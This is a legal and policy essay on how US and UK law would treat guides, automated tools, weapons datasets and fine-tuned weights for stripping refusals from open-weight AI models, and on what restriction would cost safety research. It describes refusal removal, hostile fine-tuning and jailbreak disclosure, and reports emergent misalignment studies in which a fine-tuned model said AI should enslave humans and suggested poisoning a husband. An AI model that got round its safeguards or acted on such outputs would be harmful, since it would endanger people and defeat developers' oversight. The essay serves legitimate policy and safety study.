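An American prosecutor would have to find a reader who committed a crime with the altered model and prove that the programmer wanted this to happen. A guide that never mentions a crime offers very little evidence of that purpose. If the programmer posted it in a chat group for would-be attackers with a message wishing them luck, the message would show the purpose. In a state that punishes knowing assistance, the programmer would probably win by arguing that the First Amendment requires purpose for publications addressed to the public, but the Supreme Court has not decided this question.

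Legislators could instead pass a new law against such guides, but they would have to defend a ban on prose under strict scrutiny. To avoid that, their lawyers might compare the guide to the flight charts that the Third Circuit discussed. The court quoted the law professor Robert Post, who wrote that charts fall outside the First Amendment because they invite readers "to assume a position of dependence and to rely on them." A court should reject this argument for a guide that explains what the reader is doing. Someone who copies commands without understanding them does depend on the guide in that way, but so does someone following a bread recipe, and the argument would strip protection from most practical writing.

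*Chiles* gives the programmer another argument. Colorado let counsellors support a young person through a gender transition but forbade them to try to change that person's identity. A law that let experts teach people how to strengthen refusals, but not how to remove them, would share some of that one-sidedness. The comparison is imperfect because instructions for altering a file do not obviously express an opinion. Haynes Boone's *Supreme Court Holds Strict Scrutiny Applies to Colorado Conversion Therapy Law* notes that the Court called viewpoint-neutral laws "a different and more difficult question", so legislators would be wise to avoid wording that singles out hostility to safeguards.

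In England, the programmer's own warnings about misuse could help the prosecution, because sections 45 and 46 of the 2007 Act depend on what the publisher believed. An author who warns that criminals will certainly use the method, even with responsible intentions, gives prosecutors strong evidence of that belief. Under section 46, prosecutors must also name in the indictment the offences they say the author had in mind. They might name fraud and computer misuse, but they would need to show that the author believed the guide would assist at least one of them.

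The outcome would then depend on the section 50 defence. The programmer would have to prove that publishing was reasonable, and could point to lawful readers, the public availability of the method, and the value of knowing how weak safeguards are. A jury would probably accept this from a security researcher with a record of reporting flaws, but might not from an anonymous author whose readers mostly wanted help with scams. Article 10 would give a court reason to interpret "reasonable" generously, but no court has yet had to decide the point.

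### The automated tool

Suppose the programmer puts the same method into a program that anyone can run with one command. No American statute clearly forbids this. The DVD-tool ban probably does not apply, because refusals do not control access to a copyrighted work. Accomplice liability again requires purpose.

The March 2026 copyright ruling in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* supports this conclusion by analogy. Record companies tried to hold Cox, an internet provider, liable for its subscribers' infringement. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* explains that a provider is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, which a copyright owner can prove by showing that the provider induced infringement or sold a service "tailored to infringement". Cox won because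 internet access has many lawful uses and Cox had not encouraged anyone to infringe.

Removing the refusals from a model on one's own computer is generally legal, even where it breaks the developer's licence. A tool for doing so is therefore tailored to a lawful act, though a criminal may find it useful. The analysis would be different for a tool that altered models specifically to write ransomware. *Cox* was not about free speech or criminal law, and a court need not follow it, but the Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Smith & Wesson* by different reasoning.

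Congress or a state could ban such tools in future. Under *Corley*, the government would need to show that the ban targeted what the tool does and did not burden much more speech than necessary. In the Third Circuit, the programmer would first have to show that the particular distribution communicated ideas. That should be possible for annotated source code that researchers study, and harder for a program that users run without reading its code. The programmer would not have to show this if the Supreme Court accepted Defense Distributed's (2026) argument that the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more".

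A judge might decide that a law against removing a model's refusals targets the content of its answers. The government has a better chance of restricting a tool that makes a model capable of hacking computer systems.

Running the tool on one's own copy of a model does not break into any computer, so the modification is not an offence under Britain's Computer Misuse Act. But the Act's hacking-tool offence covers an article that is likely to "assist in the commission of" hacking as well as one used to commit it directly. If the tool were designed for models that can attack networks unaided, and the programmer promoted it to people who wanted to attack networks, a conviction would be quite possible. In its guidance, the Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to consider lawful use, which weighs against prosecution over a general tool. The programmer could also face a charge under section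 46 on the same evidence as for the written guide. That charge would be a little stronger for the tool, because it helps criminals who could not have followed the guide.

### The weapons weights and dataset

In the last hard example, someone uploads a dataset of questions about making explosives and other weapons, paired with detailed answers, and the weights of an open model fine-tuned on that dataset. The uploader says that both are for research into dangerous models.

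People can read the dataset, so in the United States the First Amendment clearly covers it as text. The uploader might add that the Third Circuit treats the purpose of a distribution as the key to *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001). In that case, the Supreme Court held that delivering a recording of a phone call was like delivering a pamphlet, because the aim was to let people know what the speakers had said. The government would reply that nobody releases ten thousand paired examples for people to read, and that their purpose is to train a machine. Both descriptions are partly true, but a court need not choose between them when the charge is under the bomb-making statute. That law applies to information distributed "by any means", and the uploader is guilty only if they intended that someone commit a federal crime of violence.

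Other American laws could still apply to particular contents, such as missile designs or nuclear weapons data.

The weights are harder to classify. A prosecutor could argue that they contain information about explosives that a user can retrieve by asking. A defendant could answer that the statute was written for manuals and that courts should read criminal laws narrowly. If Congress legislated for weights directly, opponents could object that it was restricting this model because of the content of its output. The government would have its strongest case against a model that could design a mass-casualty weapon that people could not design from published sources alone, because it could then cite the model's capability as well as the topic of its output.

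British law would treat the dataset much like a conventional bomb manual. Detailed answers about explosives are by their nature designed to give practical help, so the uploader needs a reasonable excuse for having them under section 58. A genuine research project might provide an excuse for keeping the dataset, but posting it publicly without restriction would look reckless, and section 2 of the Terrorism Act 2006 requires only recklessness from a distributor. A dataset that paired the same questions with refusals would be treated differently because it gives a terrorist no practical help.

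Hall thinks a specially adapted model can also fall within section 58. That would probably include weights tuned on bomb recipes, though no court has confirmed this view. The uploader could answer that the model still has ordinary uses, but a jury is unlikely to be persuaded if the accompanying description advertises the model's performance on questions about detonators.

### From guide to model to output to crime

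James Perry read *Hit Man* and followed its instructions. A guide to removing a model's refusals leads to a crime less directly. A reader uses the guide to alter a model, the model produces an answer, and a person then commits the crime. These extra steps weaken liability, but how much depends on what prosecutors have to prove.

The distance between a guide and the final crime matters most under the American law of aiding and abetting, which requires that somebody actually commit the crime. The judges in *Rice* could match Perry's actions to passages in the book. A guide to removing refusals contains no passages about murder, and the answers the killer followed may exist only on the killer's laptop. Even if police recover them, the killer might have got the same answers from an unaltered model or a search engine. *Smith & Wesson* adds a legal difficulty to these practical ones, because someone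 who writes a general guide is at least as distant from the final crime as the gun manufacturers were.

Purpose makes up for much of this distance. If the author wrote the guide so that a friend's model would plan a particular bombing, a court is unlikely to care that software did some of the planning. The model is more like a timer or a calculator than a person whose free decision could relieve the author of responsibility. The decision that matters is made by the person who acts on the model's answer. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords held that a drug supplier did not cause the death of a man who freely injected himself. But Kennedy was charged with manslaughter, which required proof that he caused the death. Laws on assisting crime are designed to cover help given to people who make their own choices.

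The 2007 Act goes further, because it punishes the help itself and does not require the crime to happen. The extra step still matters, since the prosecution must show that the author held a belief about the final crime, such as fraud committed using the model's answers. Believing that a reader will strip a model's refusals is not enough, because that is usually no crime. Under sections 45 and 46, the crime the defendant expected also cannot itself be an offence of encouraging or assisting crime. An author who expects readers only to supply altered models to others therefore cannot be guilty merely because those readers would be assisting crime themselves.

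The number of human decisions also varies with the harm. Generating an illegal abuse image is itself the harmful act, and a model can do it once someone types a request. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* reflects this by covering things made for "creating, or facilitating the creation of," such images, so it can apply to a component two stages away from the image. A model that attacks computer networks by itself requires almost as little from its user. A bombing still requires someone to buy chemicals, build the device and plant it.

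American free-speech law has a version of the same distinction. *Corley* held that the "momentary intercession of human action", such as a click, does not turn a program's function into speech. That reasoning works for a tool that launches an attack when the user presses a key, but it is much less convincing when the user must question the model for an evening, judge the answers and do a week of physical work. The more someone has to understand and decide, the more a restriction on the guide resembles a restriction on teaching.

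Some offences do not require proof that the defendant caused harm. Section 58 punishes people for having certain information, and New Jersey punishes people for distributing certain files. The extra step can still make these restrictions harder to justify as necessary or proportionate, but it gives the defendant no separate defence.

### A narrow American statute

The safest American statute would follow the bomb-making law and extend it to altered models. In outline:

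1. It is an offence to distribute instructions, data, software or weights for altering an AI model, intending that someone use the altered model to commit a listed crime.
2. It is an offence to give such material to a particular person, knowing that the person intends to use the altered model for a listed crime.
3. The listed crimes are federal crimes of violence, serious attacks on computers, and producing obscene images of children or sexual images of identifiable children.
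4. Knowing that unidentified members of the public may misuse the material is not enough, and prosecutors cannot prove intent from the speaker's political opinions alone.
5. The statute creates no licensing scheme, no power to block publication in advance and no offence of possession.

This law would probably survive because *Hansen* confirms that the First Amendment does not protect purposeful facilitation of a particular crime, and the knowledge clause covers advice that has almost no lawful value. The law applies to every viewpoint, so it should be consistent with *Chiles*. Like the limits on the exception for speech integral to a crime, the list of crimes restricts the law to acts that are illegal for reasons unrelated to speech about AI. The image offences are different, but they stay within what the First Amendment allows.

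The research paper would be lawful under this statute. The general guide and the automated tool would also be lawful unless their publishers wanted someone to commit a listed crime. Whoever wrote the abuse-image guide would probably be guilty, and prosecutors would no longer have to find a reader who had made an illegal image. The person who uploaded the weapons files would be guilty only if the claim about research was false and the real aim was an attack. The private adviser would be guilty if the friend was planning a listed crime, even if the adviser hoped the friend would change their mind.

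This will disappoint anyone whose main worry is the automated tool. A separate clause could ban distributing software designed to make a model carry out serious computer attacks by itself, without requiring proof of the distributor's purpose. It would have a reasonable chance of surviving under *Corley* if it exempted testing by defenders and the government could show that it would reduce attacks. A clause against all tools that remove a model's refusals would be far more likely to fail. Congress should keep any such clause separate so that a court could strike it down and leave the rest of the law in force.

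### The British equivalent

Britain already has offences for the abuse-image guide and the private advice, and for most of the weapons release. A narrow new statute would only need to settle the doubt about adapted weights and protect people who publish general information. In outline:

1. It is an offence to supply a model, program or dataset specifically designed to give practical help with terrorism, mass-casualty weapons or serious computer misuse.
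2. The supplier must intend that use or be reckless about it.
3. A reasonable excuse is a defence, with research, journalism and security testing named as examples. Once the defendant raises it, the prosecution must disprove it.
4. Written explanations fall outside the new offence.
5. For the purposes of sections 45 and 46 of the 2007 Act, believing that unidentified members of the public will misuse published information is not enough.

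The words "specifically designed" come from Hall's proposal on hate-generating programs and would exclude a model that has merely stopped refusing requests. The reasonable-person test in section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* would be riskier for research tools, because a jury might think there is no good reason to make a model less safe.

Parliament could add authorised testing modelled on the 2026 Act, but this should not replace the general excuse, because an independent researcher may never get permission.

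A court would probably find this outline compatible with Article 10 because it aims to prevent serious crime, tells people reasonably clearly what they may not supply, and includes an excuse that allows a jury to consider the value of the work. Under it, the research paper would remain lawful, and the general guide would become clearly lawful if its author lacked a criminal purpose. The new offence would cover the automated tool only if someone had designed it specifically for one of the listed crimes, although the existing hacking-tool offence would still apply to a supplier who believed such use was likely. The new offence would also cover the weapons weights and the dataset, subject to the excuse. The abuse-image guide and the private advice would remain under the existing law, including section 75 once it takes effect.

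These predictions about new statutes are all inference. The American outline rests on firmer precedent, because Congress has used its main clauses for explosives since 1999. The most useful part of the British outline may be the fifth clause, which creates no offence. With it in place, people who publish general guides would know that prosecutors could not use an honest warning about misuse as evidence against them.

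## What restriction would do to open safety research

The narrow American statute outlined above would not affect honest research, but a legislature alarmed by an attack might pass something broader, such as a ban on publishing any recipe that makes a model behave harmfully. AI safety researchers routinely publish such recipes. The ban's harm to safety research would depend on what researchers learn from the recipes, and its benefit would depend on what the recipes add to the altered models that anyone can already download.

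### Why researchers publish failures

Researchers who find that a safeguard fails usually explain how they made it fail. Other people can then repeat the experiment to check the result, and developers can repair the flaw or avoid it in their next model. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists flaws that outsiders found after companies had released their models. Some involved languages with little training data, and others let customers remove a closed model's safeguards through the developer's own fine-tuning service.

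Regulators and courts need the same evidence. The British ban on nudification tools, for example, gives a developer a defence if it took all reasonable steps to prevent misuse. A court cannot judge whether training a model to refuse was a reasonable step without knowing how easily people can undo that training, and the developer has an obvious interest in showing that it is hard to undo.

### The emergent misalignment experiments

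In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, reported a failure they had found by accident. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they had been studying how much models know about themselves. They fine-tuned several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 examples of a coding request paired with an answer containing a security flaw. None of the code was labeled as insecure.

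GPT-4o learned to write insecure code, as expected. When asked, it rated its own alignment with human values at 40 out of 100, which led the researchers to investigate further. It refused to provide a recipe for napalm, but its answers to ordinary questions included a claim that AI should enslave humans and advice to someone tired of her husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze.

Betley's team called this "emergent misalignment", meaning that training on one narrow, flawed task had made the model behave badly on unrelated subjects. The model gave malicious answers 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9 percent on a larger set, while ordinary GPT-4o almost never did. The team also fine-tuned a comparison model to stop refusing harmful requests. The model trained on insecure code gave malicious answers to innocent questions much more often than the comparison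 model did, so a loss of refusals could not explain the effect. The finding worried people because companies often fine-tune models for narrow tasks and could cause the same damage without noticing.

The team released its training examples, and other groups built on them within months. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and also produced it with bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They found a pattern of activity inside the misaligned models, which they called a "toxic persona", and it sometimes gave a warning before ordinary tests detected anything wrong. They also found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to repair the model trained on insecure code. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues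 traced similar patterns in four open-weight models to web pages about villains and domination.

Later studies made the finding look less alarming. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) noted that Betley's team had picked the eight questions behind the 20 percent figure because they produced interesting answers. The study confirmed the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. Models usually learned the coding task before they became misaligned. In 71 percent of the affected training runs, stopping early avoided misalignment while keeping at least 90 percent of the new skill.

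The repairs have also had mixed results. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but the effect depended largely on the length of the training answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work in which three fixes reduced the bad behaviour, but some of it reappeared in particular contexts. Companies that want a more resistant model can now consult *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which ranks eight open models by how badly thirteen fine-tuning datasets affect them.

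### What a ban would have stopped

If a law had forbidden publishing data or instructions for making a model behave harmfully, Betley's team could still have run the experiment, announced the result and told OpenAI privately. OpenAI could have investigated its own model. But Schreiber and Goldstein, who work at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, needed the training set-up to discover that the effect is rarer than it first seemed and usually avoidable. Without outsiders like them, the public would have had only the 20 percent figure and the developer's account of it.

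The ban might have prevented the original experiment too, because Betley's team adapted its examples from data that other safety researchers had published in 2024.

A more precise ban would not solve the problem. If it covered only recipes for removing refusals, it would miss the insecure-code examples, since the model trained on them still refused to explain napalm. But it would cover the recipe for the comparison model, which the team needed to rule out another explanation. The insecure-code recipe is also of little use to criminals, because the resulting model is malicious at unpredictable moments and may still refuse their requests.

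### Testing a defence with known attacks

Research on defences depends on published attacks even more directly, because a safeguard for an open-weight model is of little use unless it survives attempts to remove it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model is harder to misuse if it never learns dangerous biology. The researchers searched the training text for suspicious terms. The stricter version of their filter dropped every document containing at least two, which removed about 8 percent of the main training set. In the looser version, a second program reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored harmless ones. The researchers trained several models from scratch on the filtered text, then tested them on fairly harmless biology as a proxy for knowledge useful to a bioweapons maker.

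In tests that did not alter the models, filtering did about as well as the best existing safeguards, which train a finished model to scramble its own processing of dangerous topics. But the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant biology text, more than ten times what the existing safeguards withstood. Even fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly undid those safeguards. Filtering did not noticeably weaken the models in other subjects.

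The attacks also showed that a filtered model could still answer a question if given a passage containing the answer, as a search tool would provide. None of the defences, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied such passages. Filtering also seems to do little about toxic language or a general willingness to help with harmful requests, which require no specialist knowledge. The tests used small models answering multiple-choice questions, so the results may not carry over to a large model helping a determined person.

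O'Brien and colleagues used only attacks that other researchers had already published. If a law had kept those methods secret, the team's tests might have made the old and new safeguards look equally good, and developers would have had little reason to prefer the one that lasts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats such testing as essential, because an open-weight model's worst case includes whatever a malicious person can fine-tune it to do.

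The team also used a biology dataset that people must register to download, and it did not release the documents its filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that getting good data may be an attacker's main obstacle, since anyone who can fine-tune a model for a hundred steps can easily continue for thousands. They think collecting it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help, and that real weapons data might be much harder to assemble than the stand-in they used. If they are right, restricting datasets of real weapons instructions would prevent more misuse than restricting methods, and would do less damage to research.

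### The case for restriction

Supporters of restriction can still argue that open-weight AI differs from the fields where openness has worked. When a researcher reports a flaw in ordinary software, the company can issue a patch and users can install it, so publication eventually makes most people safer. But a published method for stripping an open-weight model's safeguards will keep working on every copy already downloaded, and defenders benefit only when the next model comes out.

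Lack of skill no longer holds many people back either, because free software automates the work. NPR describes a user of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have asked an "uncensored" model how much explosive it would take to destroy Trump Tower. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended an automated removal tool to a user who wanted AI to make scam calls. These are anecdotes, and the first may be a boast. The evidence on sexual abuse images is much firmer. According to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review governments commissioned from independent experts, altered open image models have become the most common tools for making such images with AI.

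Evidence of the gravest harms would come too late to prevent them. If an altered model helped one person start an epidemic, the damage would outweigh the value of many papers. Volokh accepts an exception to free speech for information that could cause harm on that scale. But that exception would justify restricting only material that makes such a disaster more likely, and most guides to removing refusals contain no biology.

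### What another guide adds

The best evidence on this comes from *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study by the AI security company 10a Labs of models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 original altered models. People published about 89 a month for the first 22 months, and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months, after a tool that automated the removal of safeguards appeared. The number of people or groups making them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,050.

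The research paper behind the tool had been public for most of those 22 months, so written explanations coincided with a modest supply of altered models, and automation with nearly four times as many. This supports treating tools differently from prose, as American courts already tend to do. But the comparison was not controlled, and new base models and growing public interest could explain some of the rise. 10a Labs also used an AI model to classify the listings and did not check its accuracy against human judgment.

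It is not clear that the increase in altered models led to more use of them. 10a Labs also searched the code-sharing site GitHub for applications that use or recommend altered models. People were creating about 30 a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025, but the growth sped up in mid-2025, before the tool existed. The faster growth coincided with the spread of a service that lets developers install a ready-made model with a single command. 10a Labs judged a quarter of the 1,643 applications to be explicitly malicious. Their makers apparently wanted a model that was easy to install, and someone who can install an altered model does not need a guide to making one.

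On this evidence, one more prose guide adds very little to the danger from models whose safeguards people can already remove. That would change if a developer released a highly capable model that resisted every known method. The first person to explain how to defeat its safeguards would give criminals something they could not simply download, but the developer and everyone relying on those safeguards would also learn that they do not work. The risk to the public is a good reason to delay the details while people prepare, but a poor reason to suppress them permanently.

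### Whether takedowns work

Removing an altered model from a website does little once other people have copied it. 10a Labs found 2.4 repackaged copies for each original, mostly in compressed formats that run on home computers. One account had published 936 such copies before its profile disappeared from Hugging Face, and 10a Labs says other copies of those models are still available elsewhere. NPR reports that Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the automated tool, is working to keep it available in case websites take altered models down. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, notes that export controls on software and data have worked far less well than controls on physical goods.

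Platforms have not tried very hard, though. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face and found that the site had labeled about 17 percent of them as not for all audiences. Three accounts made 52 percent of the compressed copies that 10a Labs counted, so acting against a few such accounts would affect far more models than pursuing the thousand or so original makers. Nobody has tested how quickly other people would replace those accounts.

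Takedowns will not stop a determined criminal, who needs only one surviving copy. They might still reduce casual misuse, because application developers seem to choose whatever is easiest to install.

### Whether legal risk deters researchers

The evidence on how restriction would harm safety research is patchy too. No survey seems to measure how often legal risk makes AI researchers abandon a project or leave something out of a paper. Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers wait for others to go first, share sensitive findings only with close contacts, or choose safer topics. They base this on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues. All of these people work in the field, and many wanted the rules to change. They also cite a firmer example, in which a company suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal.

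Other accounts support this. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) reports that some AI researchers have been told to redact parts of their findings. VentureBeat's *Experts call for legal safe harbor* reports that OpenAI described the New York Times's testing of ChatGPT as "hacking" when the newspaper sued it. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) accepted a narrower scope by attacking only models that its team had permission to test, which is a small but documented loss.

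*When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) finds that many academics never think about legal risk, or assume that their university's ethics board has dealt with it. The risk probably most deters researchers who have received a legal threat, as Edward Felten's team did in 2001, or who have consulted a lawyer.

Most of these examples involve closed services, where researchers mainly fear losing their accounts. Researchers who study open-weight models have no accounts to lose, so a criminal ban on recipes would threaten them for the first time, with prison as the penalty. The existing evidence may therefore understate the effect of a ban.

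### Promises not to punish research

In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to commit to two "safe harbours". Companies would not take legal action against good-faith researchers who followed agreed rules for disclosing flaws, and would not suspend those researchers' accounts. To prevent favouritism, a company could let universities or nonprofits decide who qualified. That June, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) made a similar case to American policymakers.

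Governments have done little since. The Copyright Office recommended against an exemption for such research in 2024. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* finds that none of ten state bills on advanced AI protects people who use AI in security research, although the bills regulate developers rather than researchers. The private sector has done more. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that pay people to report security flaws, introduced standard terms that companies can use to authorise good-faith testing of their AI systems. CyberScoop reports that the terms build partly on a 2022 Justice Department policy against charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law.

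A company's promise not to sue would be little help to someone who publishes a recipe for altering an open-weight model, because the company cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. If legislators created a new offence, they would have to write the protection into it.

Within two days of the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, more than 100 cybersecurity experts had signed an open letter asking the government to lift it. They argued that the models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting software flaws, and asked for an "open, scientific and transparent process" in future (Ortutay, 2026, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic*). AI Village, a group that runs public events for testing AI, helped draft the letter. In its own statement, *On Fable and Export Controls*, it argued that no model can resist every jailbreak,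 and that many of the independent developers who rely on AI to fix flaws are not US citizens.

These objections are mainly about losing a useful tool, and neither statement shows that anybody stopped doing research. But if reporting a jailbreak can lead to a product being taken off the market, its maker has a strong reason to discourage people from looking for jailbreaks.

### Who decides and who is left out

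Governments and researchers can reduce the danger in several ways without a general ban. These options differ most in who judges the research and who suffers if that judgment is wrong.

| Approach | Who decides | Who may be left out |
|---|---|---|
| Requiring criminal intent | A jury, after publication | Researchers whose opinions make jurors suspicious |
| Research defence | A court, after a charge | Hobbyists and others without credentials |
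| Authorised testers | The government, in advance | Students and independent researchers |
| Staged disclosure | The researcher, often with the developer | Users and other researchers, who learn of a flaw late |
| Vetted access | Whoever holds the model or data | People without the right connections |
| Hosting-platform rules | A private company | Lawful uploaders who have no appeal |

Requiring intent does the least damage to research, because nobody needs credentials or permission to publish. But it doesn't cover someone who carelessly posts weapons data without intending harm. A broader offence with a research defence could cover that person, but the defence helps researchers only after an arrest, and perhaps after police have seized their computers. The defence works much better if the prosecution must disprove it, as under section 58 of the Terrorism Act. It must also cover publication,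 and the defence British ministers have promised security researchers may not do so.

Authorising testers in advance makes sense when the test itself may produce something illegal. Britain is taking this approach to models that might generate sexual abuse images, and few people would want that testing open to everyone. For other research, requiring authorisation would let a government choose who may find out that an approved safeguard does not work.

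Staged disclosure lets the people who understand a finding best decide how to release it. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* quotes a model's dangerous answer about ricin but cuts it off before the usable steps. The researchers reserved their raw attack data for researchers and safety teams who ask for it, and promised to notify the developers of the five open models before releasing any of it. The delay between notice and release should have a fixed end, or a developer could keep asking for more time. The delay also achieves less for an open-weight model, because the developer can fix only future versions.

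Vetted access is a good way to share dangerous datasets, which only a few specialists among a paper's readers need. It can lead to favouritism, though. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees helped people get into the company's research programmes. Independent universities or nonprofits would be better gatekeepers than the companies whose products the research might show to be flawed.

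American export law also discourages this kind of caution, because it exempts open posting but not always private sharing with colleagues abroad. The Commerce Department could fix this by exempting good-faith sharing among safety researchers, at least outside embargoed countries.

Hosting platforms are where most people get altered models, and they can remove stripped weights while leaving papers alone. The First Amendment does not stop a private company from doing this. But a crude platform rule would also hurt research. O'Brien and colleagues put both their filtered and unfiltered models on Hugging Face so that others could study the difference. A rule against every model without refusals would have removed them all, because none had been trained as a chatbot that refuses requests. Platforms would do better to target models that their makers advertise for crime and the accounts that mass-produce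 copies of them, and to let researchers appeal.
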